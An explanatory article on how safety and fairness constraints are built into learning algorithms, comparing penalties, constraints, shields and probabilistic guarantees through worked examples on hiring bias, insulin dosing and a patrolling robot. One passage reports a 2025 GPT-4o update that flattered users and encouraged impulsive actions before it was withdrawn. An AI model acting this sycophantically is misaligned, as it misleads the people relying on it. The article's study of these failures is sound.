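# Safety and fairness constraints on learning algorithms: what they guarantee and when they fail

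## Learning algorithms and the ways to forbid an outcome

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes data and returns a rule for making predictions or decisions. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, hospitals to choose treatments, and companies to sort job applications. The algorithm searches for a rule that scores well on some measure of success, but that rule can still do things its users would not accept, such as underrating one group of applicants or recommending an insulin dose that lowers a patient's blood sugar dangerously. Safety and fairness constraints are ways to rule out such results in advance.

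*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) represents a learning algorithm as a function a that takes all the training data, D, and returns a solution, θ = a(D). The solution might be a classifier that sorts tumours into benign and malignant, a controller for a robot, or a language model. The designer chooses an objective f, and the algorithm searches a set of candidate solutions for the θ with the highest f(θ).

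Nobody can compute f(θ) exactly, however. If the objective is accuracy, then f(θ) means accuracy over everyone the rule will ever meet, and the algorithm has only a sample of them. It therefore works with an estimate, the average over the sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the average loss over the population the risk and the average loss over the sample the empirical risk, and splits the one into the other plus a remainder:

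risk = empirical risk + (risk − empirical risk)

The remainder is the generalization gap. A rule that memorises its thousand training cases has zero empirical risk but may still fail on the next case. The usual theory assumes that each data point is drawn independently from the population the rule will later be applied to. Picking voters at random from the full electoral roll would satisfy that assumption, but a telephone poll that many people decline to answer might not.

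During training, the algorithm adjusts the solution, which is then deployed, meaning it is used on new cases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both stages for the models behind ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the company gives the model prompts, rates the responses with a weighted mix of reward signals, and updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. Staff then run a series of checks before releasing the model to users. Forbidding an outcome before deployment means judging from a limited sample how a solution will treat people outside that sample.

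### Harm without instruction

An algorithm can discriminate even when nothing instructs it to. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, gives two reasons. Two solutions may tie on the objective when only one of them is harmful, and the algorithm may then return either. Or the harmful solution may score higher because of an unanticipated link between the objective and the harm, and the algorithm will then tend to return it.

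In their simple example of the second case, an employer wants to predict the aptitude Y of job applicants from a single number X, the quality of the résumé. Applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, A and B. Aptitude is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, and its mean is +1 in A and −1 in B. Résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 for every applicant. The employer fits a straight line to past data by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error.

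The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Across the whole pool, Y has variance 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the group means, which each lie one unit from the overall mean of zero. Noise adds another 1, so X has variance 3. Since the noise is independent of aptitude, the covariance of X and Y equals the variance of Y, which is 2. The slope is therefore 2/3. X and Y both average zero, so the line passes through the origin and the best linear prediction of Y is two thirds of X.

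Now take the groups separately. The average résumé in A is 1, so the average prediction is 2/3, while the average aptitude is 1. The line underrates group A by 1/3. In B the average prediction is −2/3 and the average aptitude is −1, so the line overrates group B by 1/3. Thomas and colleagues define a discrimination statistic d(θ) as the mean prediction error in A minus the mean prediction error in B, which here is

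d = −1/3 − 1/3 = −2/3, or about −0.67

on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. By this definition the line discriminates in favour of B.

A noisy résumé is weak evidence, so the least-squares line pulls every prediction toward the overall average, which lowers predictions for the group above the average and raises them for the group below it. Khani and Liang (2019) proved the general rule for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. When there is one feature and the target equals the quantity that feature measures, as here, the gap is the noise's share of the variance in X times the difference between the group means, or 1/3 times 2. They also added noise to three real datasets. The disparity between groups grew in the two where the groups had different distributions (school grades and community crime rates), but not in the third, on law students,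 where the groups were similar.

Several natural remedies do not change the gap. More data does not help because the calculation above already uses the whole population. When Thomas and colleagues drew 10,000 separate training sets of 1,000 applicants each, the fitted lines had an average gap of −0.67, the same as with an infinite sample. Balancing the groups or hiding group membership does not help either, because the groups are already equal in size and the line uses only X. The records also have no bias to correct, because the aptitudes in the training data are the true ones.

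Two thirds of X has the lowest squared error of any linear predictor based on X. Thomas and colleagues mistakenly state that it has the lowest of any predictor based on X. The best predictor of any kind is x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), a slightly bent curve. Its gap is about −0.65, barely different from the linear predictor's, so their argument still holds.

A line of slope b has a gap of 2b − 2, so the gap is zero only when the slope is 1, which amounts to taking each résumé at face value. But any line with that slope has a mean squared error of at least 1, compared with 2/3 for the least-squares line. The least-squares line therefore scores higher on the objective than any line without a gap, and maximising the objective more carefully will not change that.

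The employer could also reveal the group to the algorithm and fit one line for each. Both lines then have slope 1/2, with intercepts of +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B, and the mean error in each group is zero. Thomas and colleagues point out that this requires knowing every new applicant's group, which résumés often omit, and having enough data on each group. With only five people from each of two differently shaped groups, separate lines produced an average gap of 0.42. Separate lines also treat people differently when they differ only in group, a problem Khani and Liang analyse. In the example, two applicants from different groups with identical résumés receive predictions one point apart.

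Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the definition of unfairness in this example to T. Anne Cleary, a researcher in educational testing. In the 1960s she called a test biased against a subgroup if predictions from a common regression line were consistently too high or too low for its members. This is one definition among many, and another can show an advantage for the opposite group. Suppose the employer accepts everyone whose predicted aptitude is above zero. Of the applicants whose true aptitude is above zero, the rule accepts about 84 per cent in group A and about 68 per cent in group B, even though the line's average errors favour B. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) reports a similar gap among qualified applicants in a simulated lending exercise, where a credit score built only from assets, debt and income gave more-educated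 applicants higher rates of both correct and mistaken approval.

### Where a prohibition can go

To forbid an outcome, a user must first express it in a form that a computer can check. The user does this with a constraint measure, a function g of the solution that is positive when the solution's behaviour is unacceptable and zero or negative otherwise. For the job applicants, g(θ) could be the size of the gap minus 0.1. The least-squares line is then unacceptable, because its g is about 0.57.

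The 0.1 is a threshold, the largest amount of the unwanted thing that the user will tolerate. Thresholds often apply to harms that no solution can avoid completely. For instance, a user might accept any tumour classifier that labels a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

Many of the systems that people want to constrain make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. Such a system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a case that Thomas and colleagues study in simulation, the policy sets how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a constraint on a policy. A popular one requires that the total safety cost of an episode, averaged over episodes, not exceed a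 threshold. Stricter versions require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step, with probability 1. A policy can satisfy the average constraint but violate a stricter one, because an average allows a rare disastrous episode if the others are mild enough.

With g in hand, a user or designer can put the prohibition in any of four places.

One way to try to forbid an outcome is to subtract a penalty for it from the objective, such as points for every hour of low blood sugar, and have the algorithm maximise what remains. Thomas and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because a solution may still violate it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Someone also has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty.

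A second way to forbid an outcome is to let the algorithm search only among solutions with g(θ) ≤ 0. This works well when somebody knows which solutions those are, as engineers sometimes do for a machine whose physics they understand. The employer does not know, because whether a given line has a gap under 0.1 depends on the true distribution of applicants, and the employer has only a sample from it. Doctors face the same difficulty. Thomas and colleagues ran diabetes simulations in which the algorithm could choose only from a range of dose settings like one a specialist might supply, and they deliberately used a range that still contained settings causing frequent low blood sugar.

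The prohibition can also apply to the algorithm itself. Here the requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability, the largest accepted chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. The randomness lies in the data. With δ = 0.05, if one could collect a great many training sets and run the algorithm on each, at most about one run in twenty would return an unacceptable solution. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet this requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*; theirs test a candidate solution on held-out data before returning it. The user supplies g and δ, and the work of meeting them falls to the algorithm's designer, who is more likely to know statistics. The arrangement has a limit that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out: a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns, but it cannot regulate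 one that somebody else's algorithm has already trained.

The last place to forbid an outcome is the individual action at run time. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as a system that restricts an agent's actions both during learning and at test time. An insulin pump with a shield might block any dose above a safe limit, whatever the policy recommends. Shields suit harms that can be recognised in a single action. They are a poor fit for the employer's problem, because the gap of −0.67 is a difference between two averages and can't be seen in any single prediction.

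Designers can impose a constraint at more than one stage. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) applies a penalty during the controller's training and, in operation, corrects any command that would break the constraint.

### Harms nobody specified

All four methods require g to be defined in advance. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour "that the user never considered" or the problem of giving machines a sense of morality. The other methods have the same limit, whether or not their designers state it, because a penalty or a shield can act only on what someone has chosen to measure.

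The job applicant example shows how narrow this protection can be. Suppose the employer forbids the gap in average errors, and the algorithm returns the line of slope 1. If the employer still accepts everyone with a prediction above zero, it accepts the same people as before, because two thirds of X is positive exactly when X is. The constraint holds, but qualified applicants still have an 84 per cent chance of being accepted in one group and a 68 per cent chance in the other.

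Even a hiring rule based on perfect predictions can disadvantage some applicants. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a hypothetical company that can predict exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires those above a cut-off. The rule makes no errors and ignores sensitive attributes, yet it disadvantages people who will take the parental leave the company offers. Developers can write a constraint against this only once someone has noticed the problem.

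Foreseeing a harm may not be enough to prevent it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had discussed the risk of such sycophancy internally for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no pre-launch test measured it. The formal evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. The harm got through because nobody had turned it into a measure that could block a release. OpenAI has since moved to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

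## Why a penalty may not prevent what it penalises

Once someone has defined a measure of a harm, the easiest way to use it is as a penalty. Let h(θ) be the amount of harm a solution does, such as the size of the gap between two groups of job applicants, and let c be the most that the user will tolerate. With a penalty, the algorithm maximises

f(θ) − λh(θ)

With a constraint, it maximises f(θ) over only those solutions for which h(θ) ≤ c. The constraint measure g is then h − c.

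The penalised objective replaces the limit c with a weight λ, which sets how much gain in f offsets one unit of harm. When λ is 2, an extra unit of harm improves the objective if it comes with a gain in f of more than two units.

If λ is raised until each unit of harm lowers the score by more than a solution could gain from it, the best-scoring solution should stay within the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) states a theorem that supports this argument when f is concave and h is convex. Roughly, this means that a blend of two solutions scores at least as well as the average of the two and does no more harm than their average. If some solution also does strictly less harm than c, and the penalty applies only to the excess of h over c, then the penalised problem has exactly the same best solutions as the constrained one for every λ above a certain finite value. That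 value is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the best achievable f would rise if the user relaxed c a little.

Anyone who relies on this argument assumes that a large enough weight exists even when the problem has a less convenient shape, that they can find it, and that the algorithm finds the best solution. Each assumption can be false even when h measures the harm perfectly. Faulty detectors, which let a model avoid the penalty while still causing the harm, are a separate problem.

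### Choosing the weight

The job-applicant example has the convenient shape, so some weight does work there. Suppose the two groups have average aptitudes of +μ and −μ, and the employer minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the absolute gap. For a line of slope b, with b at most 1, the mean squared error is (1 + μ²)(1 − b)² + b² and the absolute gap is 2μ(1 − b). Setting the derivative of the penalised sum to zero gives

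gap = 2μ(1 − λμ) / (2 + μ²)

until λ reaches 1/μ, after which the gap is zero. With μ = 1 and no penalty, this is the gap of 2/3 found earlier. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes a λ of 0.85.

If the group averages are +0.5 and −0.5 instead, the employer needs a larger weight, about 1.55, even though the groups are closer together. Changing the slope now closes less of the gap, so the penalty has a weaker effect on the slope. Keeping the old weight of 0.85 would leave a gap of about 0.26. Setting the weight too high reduces accuracy. With averages of ±1, a weight of 1.55 removes the gap altogether but raises the mean squared error to 1, when an error of 0.91 would have met the limit.

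So the right λ depends on μ, a fact about the population that the employer doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with simulations. They read a suitable weight off the resulting plots, and note that a real user wouldn't have those plots. (The weight they report, about 4.9, does not match the objective they print, which gives 0.85.) They also point out that a limit is easier to choose than a weight because its units mean something to the user. The limit of 0.1 is in points of aptitude, whereas λ converts points into squared points. If the employer rescored everyone on a scale ten times as wide, the same policy would need a limit of 1 and a λ of 8.5.

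The difficulty shows up in real data too. Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. Ordinary least squares underrated women relative to men by 0.28 grade points. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.1 reduced the gap only to 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. For five simulated control tasks, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest weight at which an agent still earned over 75 per cent of the reward it earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

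Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for replacing fixed penalties with constraints wherever a requirement is firm, and they ran a more direct comparison. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes in a method that adjusts the weight during training, and 15 of them brought the average to the required 70 per cent. The classifier was then 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might have found a good weight, somewhere between 1 and 2.15. But each trial is a full training run, and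 the search took seven trials in another of their examples, a network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero.

The employer can avoid some of this trouble by penalising only the part of the gap above 0.1. Any weight over 0.85 then gives a gap of exactly 0.1 when the averages are ±1, and any weight over 1.55 does the same when they are ±0.5, so a weight of 100 would work in both cases. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism and count them as a way of solving the constrained problem.

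*CSPO* (2026) explains that a finite weight is enough only for certain penalties that have a kink at the limit. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally needs a weight that tends to infinity. When the training data is noisy, large weights also magnify the noise and can make the solution overcautious. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains policies with a kinked penalty and proves that this gives the solution to the constrained problem if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The proof assumes that the best allowed solution also does best on the weighted sum of objective and constraints, which can be false when the problem is not convex.

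### When no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example where it is false. Let x be an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees, where the sine is exactly 0.5 and the cosine is about 0.87.

Minimising cos x between 0 and 90 degrees, with sin x limited to at most 0.5, gives x = 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + λ sin x instead. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where the sine is twice the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at 0 degrees, where the cosine is largest. At λ = 1 the two ends tie. No λ gives 30 degrees, because the penalised curve is arched and its lowest points are always at the ends. Penalising only the excess of sin x over 0.5 does give 30 degrees, but only with a weight above about 1.73, three times the Lagrange multiplier.

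In general, a weighted sum can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, which is the path a string would follow if pulled tight beneath the curve. A user cannot easily check whether the trade-off they need is on the envelope, because they would have to know the curve near the limit, and finding that part of the curve means solving the constrained problem.

Policies have a version of the same difficulty. The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, one of them sets the objective and the others restrict which policies the agent may use. Write V₀ for the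 long-run average of the main reward and V₁, V₂ and so on for the others, each of which must reach a required level c₁, c₂ and so on. The Lagrangian adds them up:

V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − c₁) + λ₂(V₂ − c₂) + …

With the multipliers λ fixed, this is an ordinary problem with a single combined reward, and any standard algorithm can work on it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how a penalty can fail, using an example with three states. A robot guards two areas, north and south, from a base between them. At the base it must move to one of the areas, and in an area it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each area and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, so that the robot spends a third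 of its time in each place.

The robot now earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the north and λ₂ for each step in the south. The thresholds only subtract a constant, so they don't affect the choice.

| Weights on the two areas | What scores highest | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Never visiting the area with the lower weight | That area goes unguarded |
| Equal and below 1 | Being at the base every second step | The areas share half the time but need two thirds |
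| Equal and above 1 | Never returning to the base | The robot stays in one area and the other goes unguarded |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy ties | Nothing favours the coin toss over any other policy |

Most weights therefore reward the robot for breaking the requirements, and the one remaining choice tells it nothing. More training would not help.

A penalty on the shortfall below a third, with any weight above 1, would single out the right balance of time. But whether a step in the north is worth anything depends on how much time the robot has already spent there and will spend later, so no fixed number of points for being in the north can express this penalty. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove that a class of goals, including those with constraints, cannot be written as a fixed reward for each state and action. This bears on Richard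 Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat the hypothesis as true only of goals that meet certain requirements, which they aim to specify in full.

### The right value without the right policy

The monitoring problem seems to contradict a well-known theorem. For any multipliers of zero or more, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the best result achievable under the constraints, because the added terms never lower the value of a policy that meets the constraints. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this upper bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the true optimum. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019)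 prove that this gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes, provided that the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with some margin.

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's long-run rewards are complicated functions of its action probabilities, but each is a weighted sum of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. Written in terms of shares, the problem is therefore linear over a convex set, so it has no duality gap.

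The theorem does hold for the robot. With both weights at 1, every policy earns 1 point per step, and subtracting the two thresholds of 1/3 each leaves 1/3, which is the share of time the robot spends at the base under the coin toss. The multipliers thus give the correct *value* of the best policy, but they do not identify which policy achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state formally that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too, and in this case every policy does.

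Such ties should be common. A problem with one fixed reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but the best policies for a constrained problem are often all random. A robot that never chose at random, for example, would always leave the base in the same direction. When every solution of the constrained problem is random, some non-random policy must score as well as the solution under the best multipliers. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the right multipliers, fold the constraints into one reward and solve the result. The paper makes an exception for limits so extreme that one of the rewards dominates.

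### Weights that change during training

Many algorithms adjust the penalty weights, or multipliers, during training. They start each multiplier at or near zero, raise it while the policy falls short of the requirement, and lower it when the policy does better than required. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. This method removes the need to guess λ, but it does not break the tie.

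In the robot's case, the multipliers stay close to 1. While the north's multiplier is slightly below 1, the best response is to leave the north at once, so the shortfall there grows and the multiplier rises. When it passes 1 and is the larger of the two, the best response is to stay there permanently. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this process for 1,000 rounds of ten steps, and the policy switched between leaving with certainty and staying with certainty, neither of which is a solution. Averaged over all the rounds, though, the robot spent a third of its time in the north, as required.

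If an agent keeps updating the multipliers on its penalties and keeps responding to them optimally, its behaviour over time provably meets every constraint with probability 1 and earns close to the best possible reward. But this guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, so an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may get one that violates a constraint. One proposed remedy is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and to keep updating them after deployment.

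Measuring the costs more accurately would not stop the switching. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for any given policy the multiplier's objective is linear in λ, so the best λ is always at one extreme or the other, even if the cost is known exactly. The resulting swings can be large. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

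Researchers have found ways to damp the swings. Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, replaces each gradient (the direction of the next update) with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path inward toward a solution. They prove that the last policy then converges in an idealised setting, and show that changing only the multiplier's updates or only the policy's is not enough in general. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. On the angle problem, where plain updates do not converge, Ramirez and colleagues found that damped updates reached the right answer at every limit they tried.

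Many guarantees still concern averages. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) bounds a multiplier method's average loss of reward and average violation of the constraint when the agent sees only part of its situation.

### Limits on the worst moment

The zero-gap theorem also covers only constraints on costs summed over time. Users often care about the peak instead, such as the highest force a robot ever applies to a person. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the peak cost can leave a duality gap, even in a problem with one decision.

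At each step the agent either stops or continues. Stopping earns 4 points, costs nothing and ends the episode. Continuing earns 8 points at a cost of 0.5 and leads back to the same choice. Each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the agent stops with probability p each time, its expected total reward is

(8 − 4p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

which falls from 80 when it never stops to 4 when it stops immediately. The peak cost is 0.5 if the agent continues even once and zero otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)/2. Suppose the user sets a limit of 0.4 on this. Then p must be at least 0.2, and the best allowed policy stops with probability exactly 0.2 and earns about 25.7.

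With a penalty of weight λ on the expected peak, the score is the reward minus λ times a linear function of p. The reward curve sags in the middle, and subtracting a straight line doesn't change that, so the highest score is always at one end. When λ is below 152, the agent never stops, which the constraint forbids. When λ is above 152, it stops at once and loses more than four fifths of the reward it could have had. At 152 the two ends tie, and the dual problem's best bound is 64.8, far above the true optimum of 25.7.

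In the monitoring problem the right policy at least tied for the highest score, but here it does not at any weight. The occupancy measure no longer helps, because the peak of an episode is not a weighted sum of the time spent in each state. Penalising the excess over 0.4 would work, but only with a weight above about 543, more than three times the best multiplier.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore use an objective that minimises the larger of the scaled-down reward loss and the violation of the limit. They prove that, with a suitable scale, the best solution to this objective earns at least as much as the best allowed policy and exceeds the limit by no more than a small amount chosen in advance.

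### What a sample can hide

In all the examples so far, the objective is known exactly. In practice the algorithm has only a sample, so a penalty applies to the harm in that sample.

For the job applicants with averages of ±1, a large enough weight λ leaves the fitted line with no gap in the training data. The line's slope is then the difference between the groups' average aptitudes divided by the difference between their average résumé scores. If the noise in the résumés happens to be slightly higher on average in one group, the slope is wrong and the line has a gap among future applicants. This true gap exceeds 0.1 in about 62 per cent of samples with 50 people from each group, and in about 11 per cent of samples with 500 from each. Increasing λ further makes no difference, because the gap in the sample is already zero.

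Thomas and colleagues also found in simulations that penalised regression always returned an answer, and that with little data the answer often discriminated too much, even when the penalty had a large weight. On the student grades, a penalty weight of 1 left an average gap of only 0.04, but they judged that the gap would still exceed a limit of 0.05 more than 5 per cent of the time. In their simulated insulin experiment, an algorithm with a penalty on low blood sugar often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common.

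Replacing the penalty with a constraint on the same sample would not solve this. Suppose the employer requires the gap in the training data to be at most 0.1. A larger gap would improve accuracy, so the fitted line will sit exactly at the limit, and its true gap will by chance exceed 0.1 in about half of all samples. With more data, the true gap exceeds the limit by a smaller amount, but still in about half of samples. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new cases, but they reply that penalties generalise no better. That is a fair defence of constraints against penalties, though it gives the user no assurance about new cases.

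### Trade-offs that are meant

Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties because they weaken accountability. Others can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing that limit visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A team could let a fairness gap grow to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy without having to disclose the gap it accepted.

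Ramirez and colleagues consider several objections to their own position. Penalties are simple to use and often good enough, while constrained training can oscillate and may need extra settings. These objections concern convenience, and better methods may remove them. The more serious objection is that many quantities are not requirements. A developer may want a smaller model or shorter answers without considering any particular size or length unacceptable. A hard limit would then be arbitrary, and a penalty would describe the developer's aim more accurately, because it sets an exchange rate between that quantity and the model's other objectives. Ramirez and colleagues agree, and confine their argument to requirements that are not negotiable.

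One application can call for both a penalty and a constraint. In the diabetes example, Thomas and colleagues note that high insulin levels have some harmful long-term effects, so a good policy should inject less insulin when it can. A penalty suits this mild harm, which can be weighed against good control of blood sugar. Dangerously low blood sugar can kill, so they make avoiding it a constraint and would not let an algorithm trade any increase in it for better average control.

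## What "safe with 95% probability" can mean

Because a sample may not represent new cases, a guarantee about those cases usually holds only with some probability or on average. "Safe with 95 per cent probability" is a different guarantee depending on whether the 95 per cent refers to a model's answers, a robot's runs, or the training sets a developer might have collected.

In the table, C is the cost of one answer or one run, c is the limit on it, and E is the average. As before, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns from data D, and g is positive when that solution is unacceptable. Dₙ is a data set of n points.

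| Kind of guarantee | Formula | Meaning | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | E[C] ≤ c | Over many answers or runs, the average cost stays within the limit | A disastrous answer among many harmless ones |
| High probability over the training data | Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | At most a share δ of training sets lead to an unacceptable solution | An unlucky training set that leads to a solution far over the limit |
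| Every run | Pr(C ≤ c) = 1 | No run goes over the limit | Harm of exactly c on every run |
| In the limit | lim g(a(Dₙ)) ≤ 0 as n → ∞ | Any violation shrinks to nothing as the data grow | A violation of any size with the data at hand |

Guarantees in the limit can also concern training time, with n counting the rounds of training.

### What an average permits

Suppose a scoring model gives each of a language model's answers a harm score, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, and the user requires an average score of at most zero. If 99 prompts get answers that score −1 and one gets an answer that scores +90, the average is (−99 + 90)/100 = −0.09, so the language model satisfies the constraint.

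Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". One experiment began with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint already held. To prevent this, they replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The average in the example then becomes 0.9, which breaks the limit. Training on this measure did reduce the number of unsafe answers. With a limit of zero, the new rule forbids every harmful answer, because nothing can offset a positive cost.

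Developers use averages because they are easier to work with. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models to be helpful within a limit on harm, replaces a constraint on every possible answer with one on the average cost, because it is hard to guarantee that every answer is safe. An average cost also has the same mathematical form as an average reward, so the multiplier methods of the previous section can handle it.

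*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a limit on average damage with a limit on damage in every episode. At each step an agent goes left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must be at most 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step does just as well, earning 5 points on average. But it does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes, and 20 or more in about one in 38.

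A system that acts at random is hard to keep within a limit on every run. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that its chance of producing something harmful is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training. Guarantees for every run therefore tend to come from proofs about systems that can be described mathematically.

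Some guarantees, including many for multiplier methods, average over the rounds of training, so an especially safe round can make up for a violation in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call these "error cancellations" in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Other guarantees cover a mixture, where the user deploys one of the policies from training, picked at random. As *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains, the constraint then holds only on average over the pick. If one policy crashes in 10 per cent of runs and another never crashes, an equal mixture of them meets a 5 per cent limit, but a user who picks the first gets a robot that crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

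A limit on average cost can also limit the chance of an unsafe run if the cost counts unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of a run containing any unsafe step is at most the average number of unsafe steps per run. If that average is at most 0.05, then at most 5 per cent of runs contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost on this fact, and notes that limiting the average is not equivalent to limiting the chance. The limit on the average can be stricter. If 1 per cent of runs contain ten unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the average is 0.1, which breaks the limit of 0.05 even though 99 per cent of runs are safe.

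### Guarantees that need a large sample

A guarantee that holds only as the sample size approaches infinity may not hold for the sample a tester has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model on held-out prompts with Student's t-test, a standard way to put an upper bound on an average. The test's stated confidence is exact only if sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need the approximation.

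The approximation can be poor when harm is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, the limit is 0.5 per cent, and a tester checks 100 answers. The probability that none of them is harmful is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case the sample has an average of zero and no spread, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero. The test therefore passes this unsafe model about 37 per cent of the time, although its nominal failure probability is 5 per cent.

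The Clopper–Pearson method avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. After 100 harmless answers, its 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 per cent, so the model fails the test.

### Two numbers in one statement

A test report might state with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is, not what share of the answers are safe.

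Suppose a tester draws 299 of a model's answers at random and, only if none is harmful, will claim that the model's rate of harmful answers is at most 1 per cent. If the true rate is above 1 per cent, the chance of a clean sample is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5 per cent. The tester would therefore wrongly make the claim in fewer than one in twenty tests of such a model.

Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the tolerated rate of violations (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*). In the tumour example of Thomas and colleagues, the tolerated rate is the share of malignant tumours that a classifier may miss, and δ sets the confidence. Lowering δ makes training less likely to produce an unacceptable classifier, but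 an acceptable one may still miss as many tumours as before.

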